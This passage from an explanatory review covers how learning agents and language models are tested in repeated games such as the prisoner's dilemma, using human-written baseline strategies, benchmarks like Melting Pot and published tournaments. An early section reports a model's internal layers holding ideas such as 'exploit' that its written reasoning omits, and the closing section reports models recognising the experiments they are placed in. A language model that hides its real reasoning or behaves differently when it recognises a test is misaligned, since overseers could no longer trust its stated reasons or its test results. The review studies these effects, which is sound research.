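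|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The reasoning clearly affects the model's choice, because its likely move changes a great deal between the first sentence of reasoning and the last. But reasoning can also make the choice worse. Against Tit for Tat, where the best move is to cooperate, the model was twice as likely to cooperate before reasoning as after. In 94.6 percent of the rounds in which it misidentified this opponent's strategy at the end of its reasoning, it had identified it correctly earlier.

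The order in which beliefs and moves settled suggests that the model's beliefs about its opponent guide its moves. Its belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through the text for an opponent that always defects and 88 percent of the way through for Tit for Tat, while its choice of move typically settled at 98 percent. For all five opponents, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than changes in the intended move predicted later changes in belief. The gap was smallest for the opponents that the model found hard to identify.

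A correct move doesn't prove that an agent has correctly identified its opponent. Against the random opponent, the model usually defected, which is right, but it misidentified the opponent three times out of four. It tended to defect when it was unsure. Players, like observers, have to infer a strategy from its moves, and grim trigger looks exactly like always cooperate until somebody defects, so the model's failure to recognise it is partly excusable.

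Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down. They used activity in the network's inner layers to estimate which words the model was disposed to produce later. In 74 percent of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploited" were among the top candidates somewhere in the inner layers but appeared nowhere in the written text. The same was true of words about punishment and retaliation in 71 percent of rounds. In one round against Tit for Tat, "exploit" appeared in the inner layers 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it.

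The written reasoning was therefore incomplete, but it is less certain that the missing ideas affected the moves. The criterion was generous, because a word counted if it was among the top twenty candidates at even one of many positions. The experimenters also didn't test whether suppressing these ideas inside the network would change the model's moves, and they name that as a next step.

An operator can do this kind of analysis only with open-weight models. For other models, a practical test is to translate the model's stated rule into the five probabilities and compare them with its play in situations where rival rules would lead to different moves. For example, if a model writes that it punishes every defection, the operator can check its cooperation rate after CD, using a frozen copy against a scripted defector to generate enough of those rounds.

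## Human-written strategies as a yardstick

A scripted defector makes a good test opponent because everyone knows in advance what it will do. Baseline strategies offer the same advantage throughout a run, even though every other agent may be changing, because they are fixed, documented and written by people.

### What a fixed opponent adds

An agent's score can rise without the agent improving. An agent that always defects earns 1 + 4*c* points a round, where *c* is the share of rounds in which its opponents cooperate. If that share rises from a quarter to a half, the agent's score rises by 50 percent, from 2 points a round to 3, although its strategy hasn't changed. Against Tit for Tat, the same agent earns 204 points in a 200-round match at both the start and the end of the run. Playing frozen copies of an agent against the same baselines at regular intervals separates changes in the agent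 from changes in its opponents.

Because the baseline's rule is public, the operator can also calculate the best score that anyone could earn against it. With the standard payoffs and long matches, these are the highest possible averages:

| Baseline | Best points per round | How to earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | Always defect |
| Always defect | 1 | Always defect |
| Random, equal probability | 3 | Always defect |
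| Tit for Tat | 3 | Keep cooperating |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3 | Keep cooperating, or always defect |

To do well against all five, an agent has to work out which one it is facing. Always cooperate and Tit for Tat behave identically until the agent defects. If the agent defects once against Tit for Tat and then returns to cooperating, it scores 5 and then 0, one point less than it would have scored by cooperating in both rounds. Against always cooperate, a trial defection reveals that the agent can score 5 points a round by continuing to defect. Against grim trigger, it reduces the agent's score from 3 points a round to 1 for the rest of the match. Whether experimenting is worthwhile depends on how common each opponent is.

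Baselines can also show whether an agent's learned strategy works outside the group it trained with. In Zhang and Zhao's simulations, welfare fell by half when trained cooperators met defectors they had not trained with. Testing agents against a baseline they have never met checks for this problem directly.

### A library of executable strategies

Baselines from the research literature used to be hard to get. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found the full original source code for only one of the well-known tournaments, Axelrod's second. They also complained that researchers tested new strategies against opponents of their own choosing, often described them too vaguely for others to rebuild, and sometimes revised them without changing their names.

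Axelrod-Python is an open-source library in which every strategy is a short program with the same interface. For example, a user can enter grim trigger (listed as Grudger) in a tournament with a few lines of code. Knight and colleagues report that the library held 139 strategies in June 2016 and more than 250 by October 2025. Early contributors included a 15-year-old student.

Contributors to the Axelrod-Python library have to supply a test with each strategy. *Writing tests for the new strategy* uses Tit for Tat as its example. In the test, Tit for Tat plays an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and its first four moves must be cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate. When chance is involved, the test fixes the seed so that the moves are the same every time. The test also checks the strategy's declared properties, such as how many rounds it remembers, whether it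 uses random numbers, and whether it uses information such as the length of the match. An operator can use these labels to leave out strategies that would have an unfair advantage. The tests run again whenever someone changes the library, now at version 4.14.0, and they cover all of its code.

Such tests catch accidental changes, but they can't show that a program does what its original author intended. For example, when Knight and colleagues restored the Fortran code for Champion, the runner-up in Axelrod's second tournament, they found that it never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves. The count could carry over from one match to the next, so a supposedly fixed strategy could respond to one opponent based on what a previous one had done. Nobody knows whether this happened in 1980. With the bug fixed, Champion came 12th in their reruns. No code survives from the first tournament,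 so any modern version of its entries is a reconstruction.

### Training strategies against the library

A collection of opponents can also be used to train strategies. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained new strategies against more than 170 opponents from the library.

The most successful was a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. The three 2s refer to the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the agent's own last two moves. These six moves can occur in 64 combinations, and the table gives a reply to each one. There are 2⁶⁴ possible tables, or about 18 billion billion, so nobody can try them all. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which by default works as follows:

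1. Start with 40 candidates and have each play the training opponents many times.
2. Keep the 10 with the highest scores.
3. Create 30 new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors.
4. Repeat for 500 generations.

This procedure tries only about 15,000 candidates. Harper and colleagues trained several other designs, including small neural networks and finite state machines, which switch between a few internal states according to the opponent's moves.

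They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first eleven places by median score. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 led with an average of 2.955 points a round, and Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. The best human-designed strategy, DBS, which tries to infer its opponent's rule during the match, came 12th.

One of the simplest trained entries, PSO Gambler Mem1, shows where the extra points come from. It is a memory-one strategy that always cooperates after CC, cooperates 52 percent of the time after CD, never cooperates after DC, and cooperates 12 percent of the time after DD. It never defects first, so it earns 3 points a round from any partner that also never does. But once it has defected against a cooperating opponent, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. Against an opponent that chooses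 at random, it defects in about 80 percent of rounds and earns about 2.70 points a round, compared with 2.25 for Tit for Tat. Against an opponent that always defects, it earns only 0.80 points a round, compared with almost 1 for Tit for Tat, because it still cooperates from time to time.

The top strategies did not earn their high scores by beating their opponents. Always defect outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, and the winning lookup table did so in about 48. None of the top 15 strategies by points was among the top 15 by matches won.

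Two facts limit what these results can tell the operator of a testbed for learning agents. The trained entries had finished learning before the tournament began, and the rules barred every player from carrying anything over between matches. If each candidate table had played 170 opponents only once, for 200 rounds, its training would still have taken about 500 million rounds, and none of them counted towards its score. A learning agent in a live run pays for its mistakes as it makes them. The trained entries' scores show what an agent can earn against this field once it has learned, but they are no guide to how quickly it should get there. (The field did include four Q-learners, which had to start afresh in every match. None of them reached the top 15.)

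The other limitation is that the strategies were tested against largely the same opponents they had trained against. Most of the entries had trained on version 2.2.0 of the library and competed in version 2.13.0, which added DBS and several other strategies. The tournament therefore shows mainly that optimisation can fit a strategy to a known set of opponents. Harper and colleagues point out that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

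### Five traits of winners

In a larger 2024 study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper varied which strategies competed. They drew a random selection of between 3 and 195 library strategies and a random match length of up to 200 rounds, then ran four tournaments with each selection: one standard, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. They repeated this about 11,400 times, for a total of roughly 45,600 tournaments. To compare fields of different sizes, they divided the number of strategies that finished ahead of an entry by the number of its rivals, so 0 means first place and 1 means last.

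Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments were trained entries from the 2017 study. Glynatsi and colleagues had expected this, because those entries were trained for this kind of tournament. Drawing the entrants at random changes the mix of opponents but adds no unfamiliar ones. Two others in the top 15 used the match length to defect in the last two rounds, which stops working when matches end at random. No strategy did well in all four types of tournament.

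The authors identify five traits that successful strategies share:

- **Be nice** when there is no noise or when matches are long.
- **Reciprocate to suit the conditions:** retaliate readily in short matches, and be generous when there is noise.
- **Be a little envious.** Winners take some advantage of their opponents, though less than strategies built for extortion do.
- **Be clever.** Complex rules can pay off.
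- **Adapt to the field.** Winners tend to cooperate about as often as the average entrant.

The advice on envy and cleverness contradicts Axelrod's. His tournaments, with 15 and 63 programs, had fewer opponents that a complicated strategy could exploit without provoking retaliation from the others.

The evidence for niceness and retaliation is fairly good. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more after mutual cooperation ranked higher, with a correlation of about 0.5, and those that cooperated more after mutual defection ranked lower, with a correlation of about 0.4. The advice to match the field's cooperation rate is harder to act on. Tit for Tat ends up near the average rate because it copies its opponents, but an agent that reached the same rate by tossing a weighted coin would do badly, so the match may be a by-product of reciprocating well rather than a cause of success.

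### The tournament of 272 strategies

Knight and colleagues ran a still larger field in their 2025 study. They combined 209 library strategies with the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and had every pair play matches of the five lengths that Axelrod used, repeating each length 250 times. The table shows some of the leading places:

| Place | Strategy | Origin | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
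| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Trained | 2.802 |
| 2 | Evolved HMM 5 | Trained | 2.788 |
| 3 | Omega TFT | Written by a person | 2.786 |
| 4 | Evolved ANN 5 | Trained | 2.784 |
| 9 | Original Gradual | Written by people | 2.757 |
| 15 | DBS | Written by people | 2.739 |
| 16 | k42r | Axelrod's second tournament | 2.735 |

Eleven of the top 15 strategies were trained. The best entry from Axelrod's tournament, k42r by Otto Borufsen, had originally come third. It plays much like Tit for Tat, but it tries to break cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. It finished only 0.067 points a round behind the winner, or about 13 points over a 200-round match. So a 45-year-old program written by one person is still a demanding baseline.

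Knight and colleagues describe the leaders as "sophisticated learners", but the trained entries were again fixed during play. Still, this tournament comes closer to testing them on new opponents. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of axelrod* show that at least 18 of the programs from Axelrod's second tournament joined the library after version 2.2.0, on which most of the training took place. Omega TFT, whose designer built it to escape feuds, rose from 12th in the library's own tournament to third in the expanded one, overtaking eight trained entries and DBS. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first in both, so the lookup table's success does not depend on having trained against every opponent. But Axelrod's programs made up less than a quarter of the field, and many are variations on Tit for Tat, so they were not a severe test.

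### Return and exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) offers a more explicit method for comparing learning agents with human-written programs. The human-written programs are 43 bots from two programming competitions held more than twenty years earlier. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1.

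The bots range from one that always plays rock to Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, which maintains many predictions of its opponent's next move and many ways of acting on them. Eighteen of the 43 are "seed" bots that the organiser supplied, several of them deliberately weak. They matter because a player that picks each move with equal probability only breaks even on average. To earn points, an agent has to find a pattern in its opponent's moves, and acting on that pattern may make its own moves predictable.

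Lanctot and colleagues therefore measured two things:

- **Population return** is the agent's average score per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43.
- **Within-population exploitability** is the average score per match of whichever bot does best against the agent.

Subtracting exploitability from return gives the aggregate score:

| Player | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
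|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, the best learner | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| PhasenBott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random, equal probability | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

PhasenBott earns nearly as much as the leaders, but one of the other bots wins 112 points a match from it, so return alone is not enough to judge a bot. No bot can exploit the random player, but the highest of 43 noisy averages against it will usually be above zero, which makes it look exploitable. Playing more matches per pairing reduces this error.

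True exploitability is the score of the best possible opponent, which usually takes too much computation to find. Lanctot and colleagues used the best opponent among their 43 bots instead, and checked this shortcut by training eight learning agents against each bot separately. The best learning agent against each bot won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent among the 43. A testbed that reports exploitability should name the opponents it tried, because a low figure may only mean that a stronger opponent has not been tried.

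PopRL trained partly against another copy of itself and partly against the 43 bots, which were also its test opponents. Two further experiments show how much this overlap can matter. In one, agents trained against 33 of the bots and then played the other 10. They won 120 to 130 points a match, whereas agents that trained and tested on all 43 won about 220. The result is an average over 50 ways of choosing the 10, so an unlucky selection can't explain the drop.

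In the other experiment, a neural network learned to predict the bots' next moves from games among 30 of them. It was right 69 percent of the time in games between those bots and 56 percent in games between the 13 it had not seen. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 67 percent when only the opponent was new, but 58 percent when only the bot whose moves it was predicting was new. The network had learned patterns that many of the bots share, but a good part of its accuracy came from patterns specific to individual bots.

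The learners in this benchmark date from 2023 or before, so their scores do not show what current agents can do. The method carries over to a testbed for social dilemmas, but with one important change, because rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can earn a lot without taking anything from the agent. The small tournament between the four simple strategies shows what would happen if someone applied the aggregate score unchanged. All figures are points per 200-round match:

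| Strategy | Population return | Most any opponent earns | Difference | Largest margin of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 450 | 1,000 | −550 | 1,000 |
| Always defect | 501 | 200 | 301 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 500 | 600 | −100 | 5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 475 | 600 | −125 | 500 |

The aggregate score puts always defect far ahead of Tit for Tat, although the two earn practically the same. Tit for Tat loses 600 points because its partners also do well. The last column avoids this by counting only how far an opponent finishes ahead of the agent. By that measure, Tit for Tat loses at most 5 points, while win-stay-lose-shift is vulnerable to steady defection. A platform for social dilemmas should report population return and this margin separately rather than subtract one from the other, because there is no obviously right way to weight them. Lanctot and colleagues also caution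 that other games may need other measures.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

The Melting Pot benchmark uses held-out opponents in games where agents can gain by cooperating. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* introduced it in 2021 with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with more than 50 games and over 250 scenarios.

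Researchers may train their agents in a game by any method and for any length of time. The test then puts some of these agents, called the focal population, into the same game with a background population they did not train with, and allows no further training. Because the agents trained with the same map and rules, a poor result points to trouble with the new partners.

In "resident mode", the trained agents are in the majority, and the test shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few unfamiliar players. In "visitor mode", they are in the minority and may have to adopt the other players' conventions. In Clean Up, for example, seven players collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. If a group has learned to share the cleaning, resident mode can test whether this arrangement collapses when one newcomer only collects apples. An agent that has learned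 to leave the cleaning to others may score very well with the agents it trained with, but visitor mode can place it among players whose conventions require it to help.

The main measure is the average reward of the trained agents, excluding the background population. Trained agents can raise this number at the background agents' expense, so Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' average reward and how equally it is distributed among them. A testbed that includes baselines among its players can do the same with almost no extra work. Readers can then distinguish a learner that earns 3 points a round while its partners also earn 3 from one that earns 3 while its partners earn 0.5.

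*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to reduce the work of creating scenarios. This makes sense in a grid world, where writing a competent player by hand takes far more effort than writing Tit for Tat. A trained partner stays fixed and can be unfamiliar, but it lacks part of what makes a baseline useful because no short rule describes its behaviour, so an observer can't calculate the best reply to it. Melting Pot's designers also planned to add newer and stronger agents to the background populations over time, which keeps the test difficult but makes scores from different editions incomparable. The paper presents these additions as an advantage, which they are if each edition has its own number.

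Later studies have not always used Melting Pot's test scenarios, which measure generalisation. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate while learning to predict their surroundings, trains and evaluates them in the original games without the test scenarios. Its scores show how well agents cooperate with partners they trained with, which was the aim of the study, but readers could easily assume that any Melting Pot score also measures generalisation. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) is closer to the benchmark's original purpose because it studies how agents adapt to other agents. It trains on six of the games, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Melting Pot also had its own contest in 2023, and the Concordia Contest of 2024 addressed generalisation in language-model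 agents.

### Choosing the baselines

No collection of baselines can represent all possible strategies. Two players can produce about 10¹²⁰ different histories in 200 rounds, and a strategy needs a reply to every one, so Knight and colleagues put the number of strategies at around 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰. An operator can at least choose baselines that behave differently from one another, but the number of named strategies is a poor measure of variety. The version of the library that Harper and colleagues used contains ten strategies that follow the majority of the opponent's past moves, differing in how far back they look and how they treat ties, and five that cooperate at random with different probabilities. The operator can pick out a dozen baselines that really differ by using the same fingerprints and clusters used to analyse learning agents.

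A reasonable set for the prisoner's dilemma would include always cooperate, always defect, a random player, Tit for Tat, a generous version of Tit for Tat, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger. Adding k42r or Omega TFT shows how an agent deals with an opponent that tries to end cycles of retaliation, and adding EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 shows how it performs against a strong trained opponent. Speed matters if the baselines play throughout a long run. DBS, for example, took six times as long to run as one of the trained finite state machines.

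The set includes weak strategies because some agents score differently only against them. Tit for Tat and PSO Gambler Mem1, for example, earn the same against every partner that never defects first, and only a poor opponent such as the random player separates them. But weak strategies can also decide the ranking. In the small four-strategy tournament, always defect came first when always cooperate was included and last when it was removed. An operator should publish each agent's score against each baseline, along with the average.

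Some baselines should stay out of the run. Learning agents adapt to whatever they meet, so a baseline that plays in the run provides a constant reference but can't test generalisation. The operator can set aside a third of the collection before the run begins and use it only against frozen copies of the agents. Variants of one strategy should be kept together, either in the run or held out, because a player that cooperates 10 percent of the time will not be very new to an agent that has trained against one that cooperates 30 percent of the time. The test also loses its value if the operator uses the results to adjust the agents, since the held-out baselines then influence training.

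Finally, the operator should publish the exact version of every baseline, because a strategy's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. The Axelrod-Python release notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces include a change to Champion in version 3.8.1 and new implementations of the first tournament's entries in version 4.8.0. Version 4.10.0 rewrote the handling of seeds to fix a bug that made parallel runs impossible to reproduce, and version 4.11.0 removed the strategies that cheat. An average over "all library strategies" also changes when the library adds strategies. Version 3.11.0 alone added eight of Axelrod's original entries, as Axelrod-Python's *Releases* show. With the version number, the list of baselines, their settings, the match lengths and the seeds, someone else can play the same opponents years later.

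## Language models against the classic strategies

A language model needs only a prompt to play in a tournament against the classic strategies, and researchers have run many such tournaments since 2025. Their findings conflict, partly because they used different prompts, opponents and match lengths.

### Evolutionary tournaments with three horizons

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Six of them had 24 players, starting with two copies each of two models and ten classic strategies. These strategies included Tit for Tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, a random player and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple rules its opponent is following and plays the best reply. In each of five phases, every player played every other under Axelrod's payoffs. Between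 phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

The chance that a match ended after any given round was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so matches lasted just under ten rounds, four rounds or 1.3 rounds on average. The prompt gave the model this chance, the payoffs and the history of the match, and told it to maximise its total score. The model wrote a reason and then C or D. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

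| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

A 75 percent chance of ending means a continuation probability of 0.25. At that value, defecting scores higher than cooperating even against grim trigger, with which cooperation is worthwhile only at 0.5 or above. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time. GPT-4o mini never defected first and was eliminated after two phases. The tournament finished with 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting. The two models' average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but GPT-4o mini earned its average while many opponents still cooperated, and Gemini's includes later phases in which almost everyone defected.

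Longer matches changed the population less. With the newer models and a 10 percent chance of ending, the Bayesian program grew from two copies to seven, GPT-4o mini gained one and Gemini gained none. The two models had the sixth- and seventh-highest scores of the twelve entries. At 25 percent the population never changed, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a sweet spot for stability. Their update rule could also explain this result. It multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounds the result, so a strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12 percent above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13 percent below. Each tournament also ran only once.

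The seventh tournament started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player. Claude cooperated again 63 percent of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Claude still finished with five copies, while GPT-4o mini fell to three, so forgiving too readily can't be the whole reason for GPT-4o mini's decline.

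The models gave written reasons for 31,949 moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. Gemini's reasons mentioned the length of the match 94 percent of the time, and those of OpenAI's models 76 percent. When matches had a 25 percent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 percent of the moves whose reasons mentioned the length and in 81.6 percent of the others. Once, in the shortest matches, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this mistake as a sign that the reasons affect the moves. That agrees with the experiment that interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence, though one mistake is weak evidence. Their count of reasons that mention the opponent is less reliable, because one classifier counted only reasons that included a guess about the opponent's strategy,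 while the other counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

### A field of 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, three Microsoft researchers used a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, a length the players knew, or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated every pairing with 20 seeds. Their prompt told the model it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma. They tried several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent results.

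The paper concludes that language models do as well as the best classic strategies, or better. This may be true, but the evidence given is weak. The text never names the models, and it reports wins and score differences instead of total points. A strategy can win most of its matches without coming near the top by points, as always defect did in Harper and colleagues' tournament.

The results on adapting to a new opponent are even harder to use. The researchers write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in their results the models recovered within 3.7 rounds of a change and the ten human participants within 5.4. They count a return to the earlier cooperation rate as recovery, but returning to it is a mistake if the opponent has switched to steady defection. The payoffs also look wrong. The models supposedly cooperated in 81 percent of rounds against fixed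 strategies and earned 4.25. If that figure is points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) has only two baselines, grim trigger and Tit for Tat, but gives a clearer comparison. In its tournament of a repeated trust game, only Qwen3-max (1.867 points per round) and GPT-5-mini (1.836) averaged more than grim trigger (1.811). Tit for Tat averaged 1.782, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was last with 1.648.

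### Strategies that models write in advance

A researcher can also ask a model for a complete strategy instead of individual moves. The strategy is then a fixed agent, and running a match takes very little compute. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. They then matched these against 11 standard human-written strategies. The cooperative and neutral strategies, most of which resembled Tit for Tat, did well, and the aggressive ones did poorly.

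Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, extended this work to four newer models but included no human-written strategies. For each model and prompt, 75 strategies played one another in 1,000-round matches. The three prompt styles were direct, refined and disguised. The direct style used the language of game theory. In the refined style, the model criticised and rewrote its direct strategies. The disguised style described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model's plan was then translated into the game.

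Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents. For every match, each agent drew a random strategy from those with the same attitude as the agent. Higher-scoring attitudes spread until one had taken over the population. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when there was no noise. The first figure in each cell is for populations that began with four agents of each attitude, and the second is for populations that began with eight aggressive agents. If scores had no effect on which attitude spread, the figures would be 33 and 67 percent.

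| Model | Direct | Disguised | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 12% | 5% / 32% | 23% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% / 24% | 24% / 65% | 21% / 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% / 36% | 19% / 60% | 27% / 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% / 22% | 12% / 46% | 4% / 28% |

When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one did in the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias. But the models wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them, so the result shows how well the strategies scored, not how the models would choose to play. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points per round from one another. Its aggressive strategies defected almost constantly and earned little more than 1, since the extra points from a first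 defection add very little over 1,000 rounds.

The four models also differed, and the company behind a model predicted the outcome better than anything else Zúñiga Bolívar recorded. Part of this may come from differences in programming, because each company's own model turned its strategies into code.

### Dilemmas played in language

In the 2024 Concordia Contest, agents described what they wanted to do in ordinary language instead of choosing from a list of moves, and another language model, acting as game master, decided what happened. Agents could bargain, make promises and argue, so the contest tested abilities that a choice between two options does not.

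Baselines are also much harder to supply for such a contest. Tit for Tat can't copy an opponent's last move when that move is a paragraph of text. The partners in the contest that Smith and colleagues describe are far harder to analyse than Tit for Tat. This is another reason to make a matrix game the default, perhaps with a chat before each match. Language scenarios can then test whether the agents' behaviour carries over.

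### Whether stronger models cooperate more

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an informal forum post, reports a round robin of about 10,000 games among more than 100 language models. The tournament included no classic strategies. Within a series of models, the larger ones defected less. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while cooperating often, and it frequently persuaded opponents into a draw. The correlation between defecting and winning was below 0.5. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice, which makes the trend across many models more believable than any single model's rank.

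Payne and Alloui-Cros's newer models also cooperated more than their older ones, except in the very short matches. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found opposite trends at different companies. It tested 25 models against one another and against fixed strategies, mostly in ten-round matches, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 and 6.3 percent in GPT-5.

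The same paper suggests that more capable Claude models cooperate more. The larger ones cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, and the small Haiku models about 40 percent. This comparison is weaker than the one for the Google and OpenAI models above, which all played against the same pool of opponents. The Haiku models played other language models as well as fixed strategies, while the larger Claude models played only fixed strategies.

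*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open-weight models in ten-round matches between language models. Cooperation did not rise or fall consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter model never cooperated, the 8-billion model always did, and the 14- and 32-billion models cooperated in 85 and 95 percent of rounds. The 7-billion-parameter models from two earlier generations, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, cooperated in 7 and 100 percent of rounds.

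These results don't support a general rule in either direction. The set-up can matter more than the model, as the cooperation rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash show:

| Experiment | End of the match | Opponents | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 10% chance per round | Mostly classic strategies | 85.2% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 10% chance per round | Mostly language models | 92.5% |
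| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 75% chance per round | Mostly classic strategies | 2.2% |
| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | Usually after round 10, as announced | Language models and fixed strategies | 28.5% |

Matches in the first and last rows have about the same average length. GPT-4o mini shows a similar drop between those two experiments, from 87.6 to 50.3 percent. The announced ending is an obvious possible cause, since some models clearly respond to one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, although Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. The prompts and opponents also differed between the two experiments. One called the moves C and D, while the other used neutral letters and had several opponents that hardly ever cooperated. Isolating the cause would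 require an experiment that changes only one of these factors at a time.

The number of players may matter too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini and two other recent models in three many-player dilemmas, including a public goods game. When successful strategies spread by imitation, large groups ended in selfish play and low welfare in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative models in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player simulations. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the selection method explains the difference. Group size is a plausible cause, because players in a public goods game can't punish free-riders individually.

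### Models that recognise the experiment

Language models are trained on text about Axelrod's tournaments. When Gemini miscalculated the length of a match, it generated a rationale for cooperating that described Tit for Tat as highly effective and listed its traits as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", which are Axelrod's terms.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' play can't be explained by memory, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents produce situations that no text describes. This rules out copying particular matches, but the models could still be following a remembered rule such as Tit for Tat, which can be played against any opponent and for any length of match. The paper's better argument is that the models played differently from one another, although they were presumably trained on the same literature.

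*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines the problem across 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied backgrounds (profile), respond to one another (interaction) and remember what they experience (memory). The prompt should not steer agents towards a result (minimal control), and agents should not recognise the experiment (unawareness). Researchers should compare the outcome with real human data (realism).

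To test unawareness, the researchers showed the instructions from these studies to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65 percent of cases. A study passed if fewer than half of the models recognised it, and only 17 percent of the studies of social dilemmas and other strategic games passed. An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 51 percent, but it covered only 39 papers, so the increase may come from the choice of papers as well as from better models. About half of the prompts contained constraints that determined the result in advance.

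A model that can name an experiment when asked may still not use that knowledge while playing. The PIMMUR study repeated five experiments under stricter rules, and the reported effects often vanished or reversed. But it enforced several rules at once, so its results don't show how much recognising the experiment contributed. Bin Tareaf tested the link more directly by asking twelve models, outside the game, whether they knew the experiment. The models' answers predicted none of the measures of behaviour.

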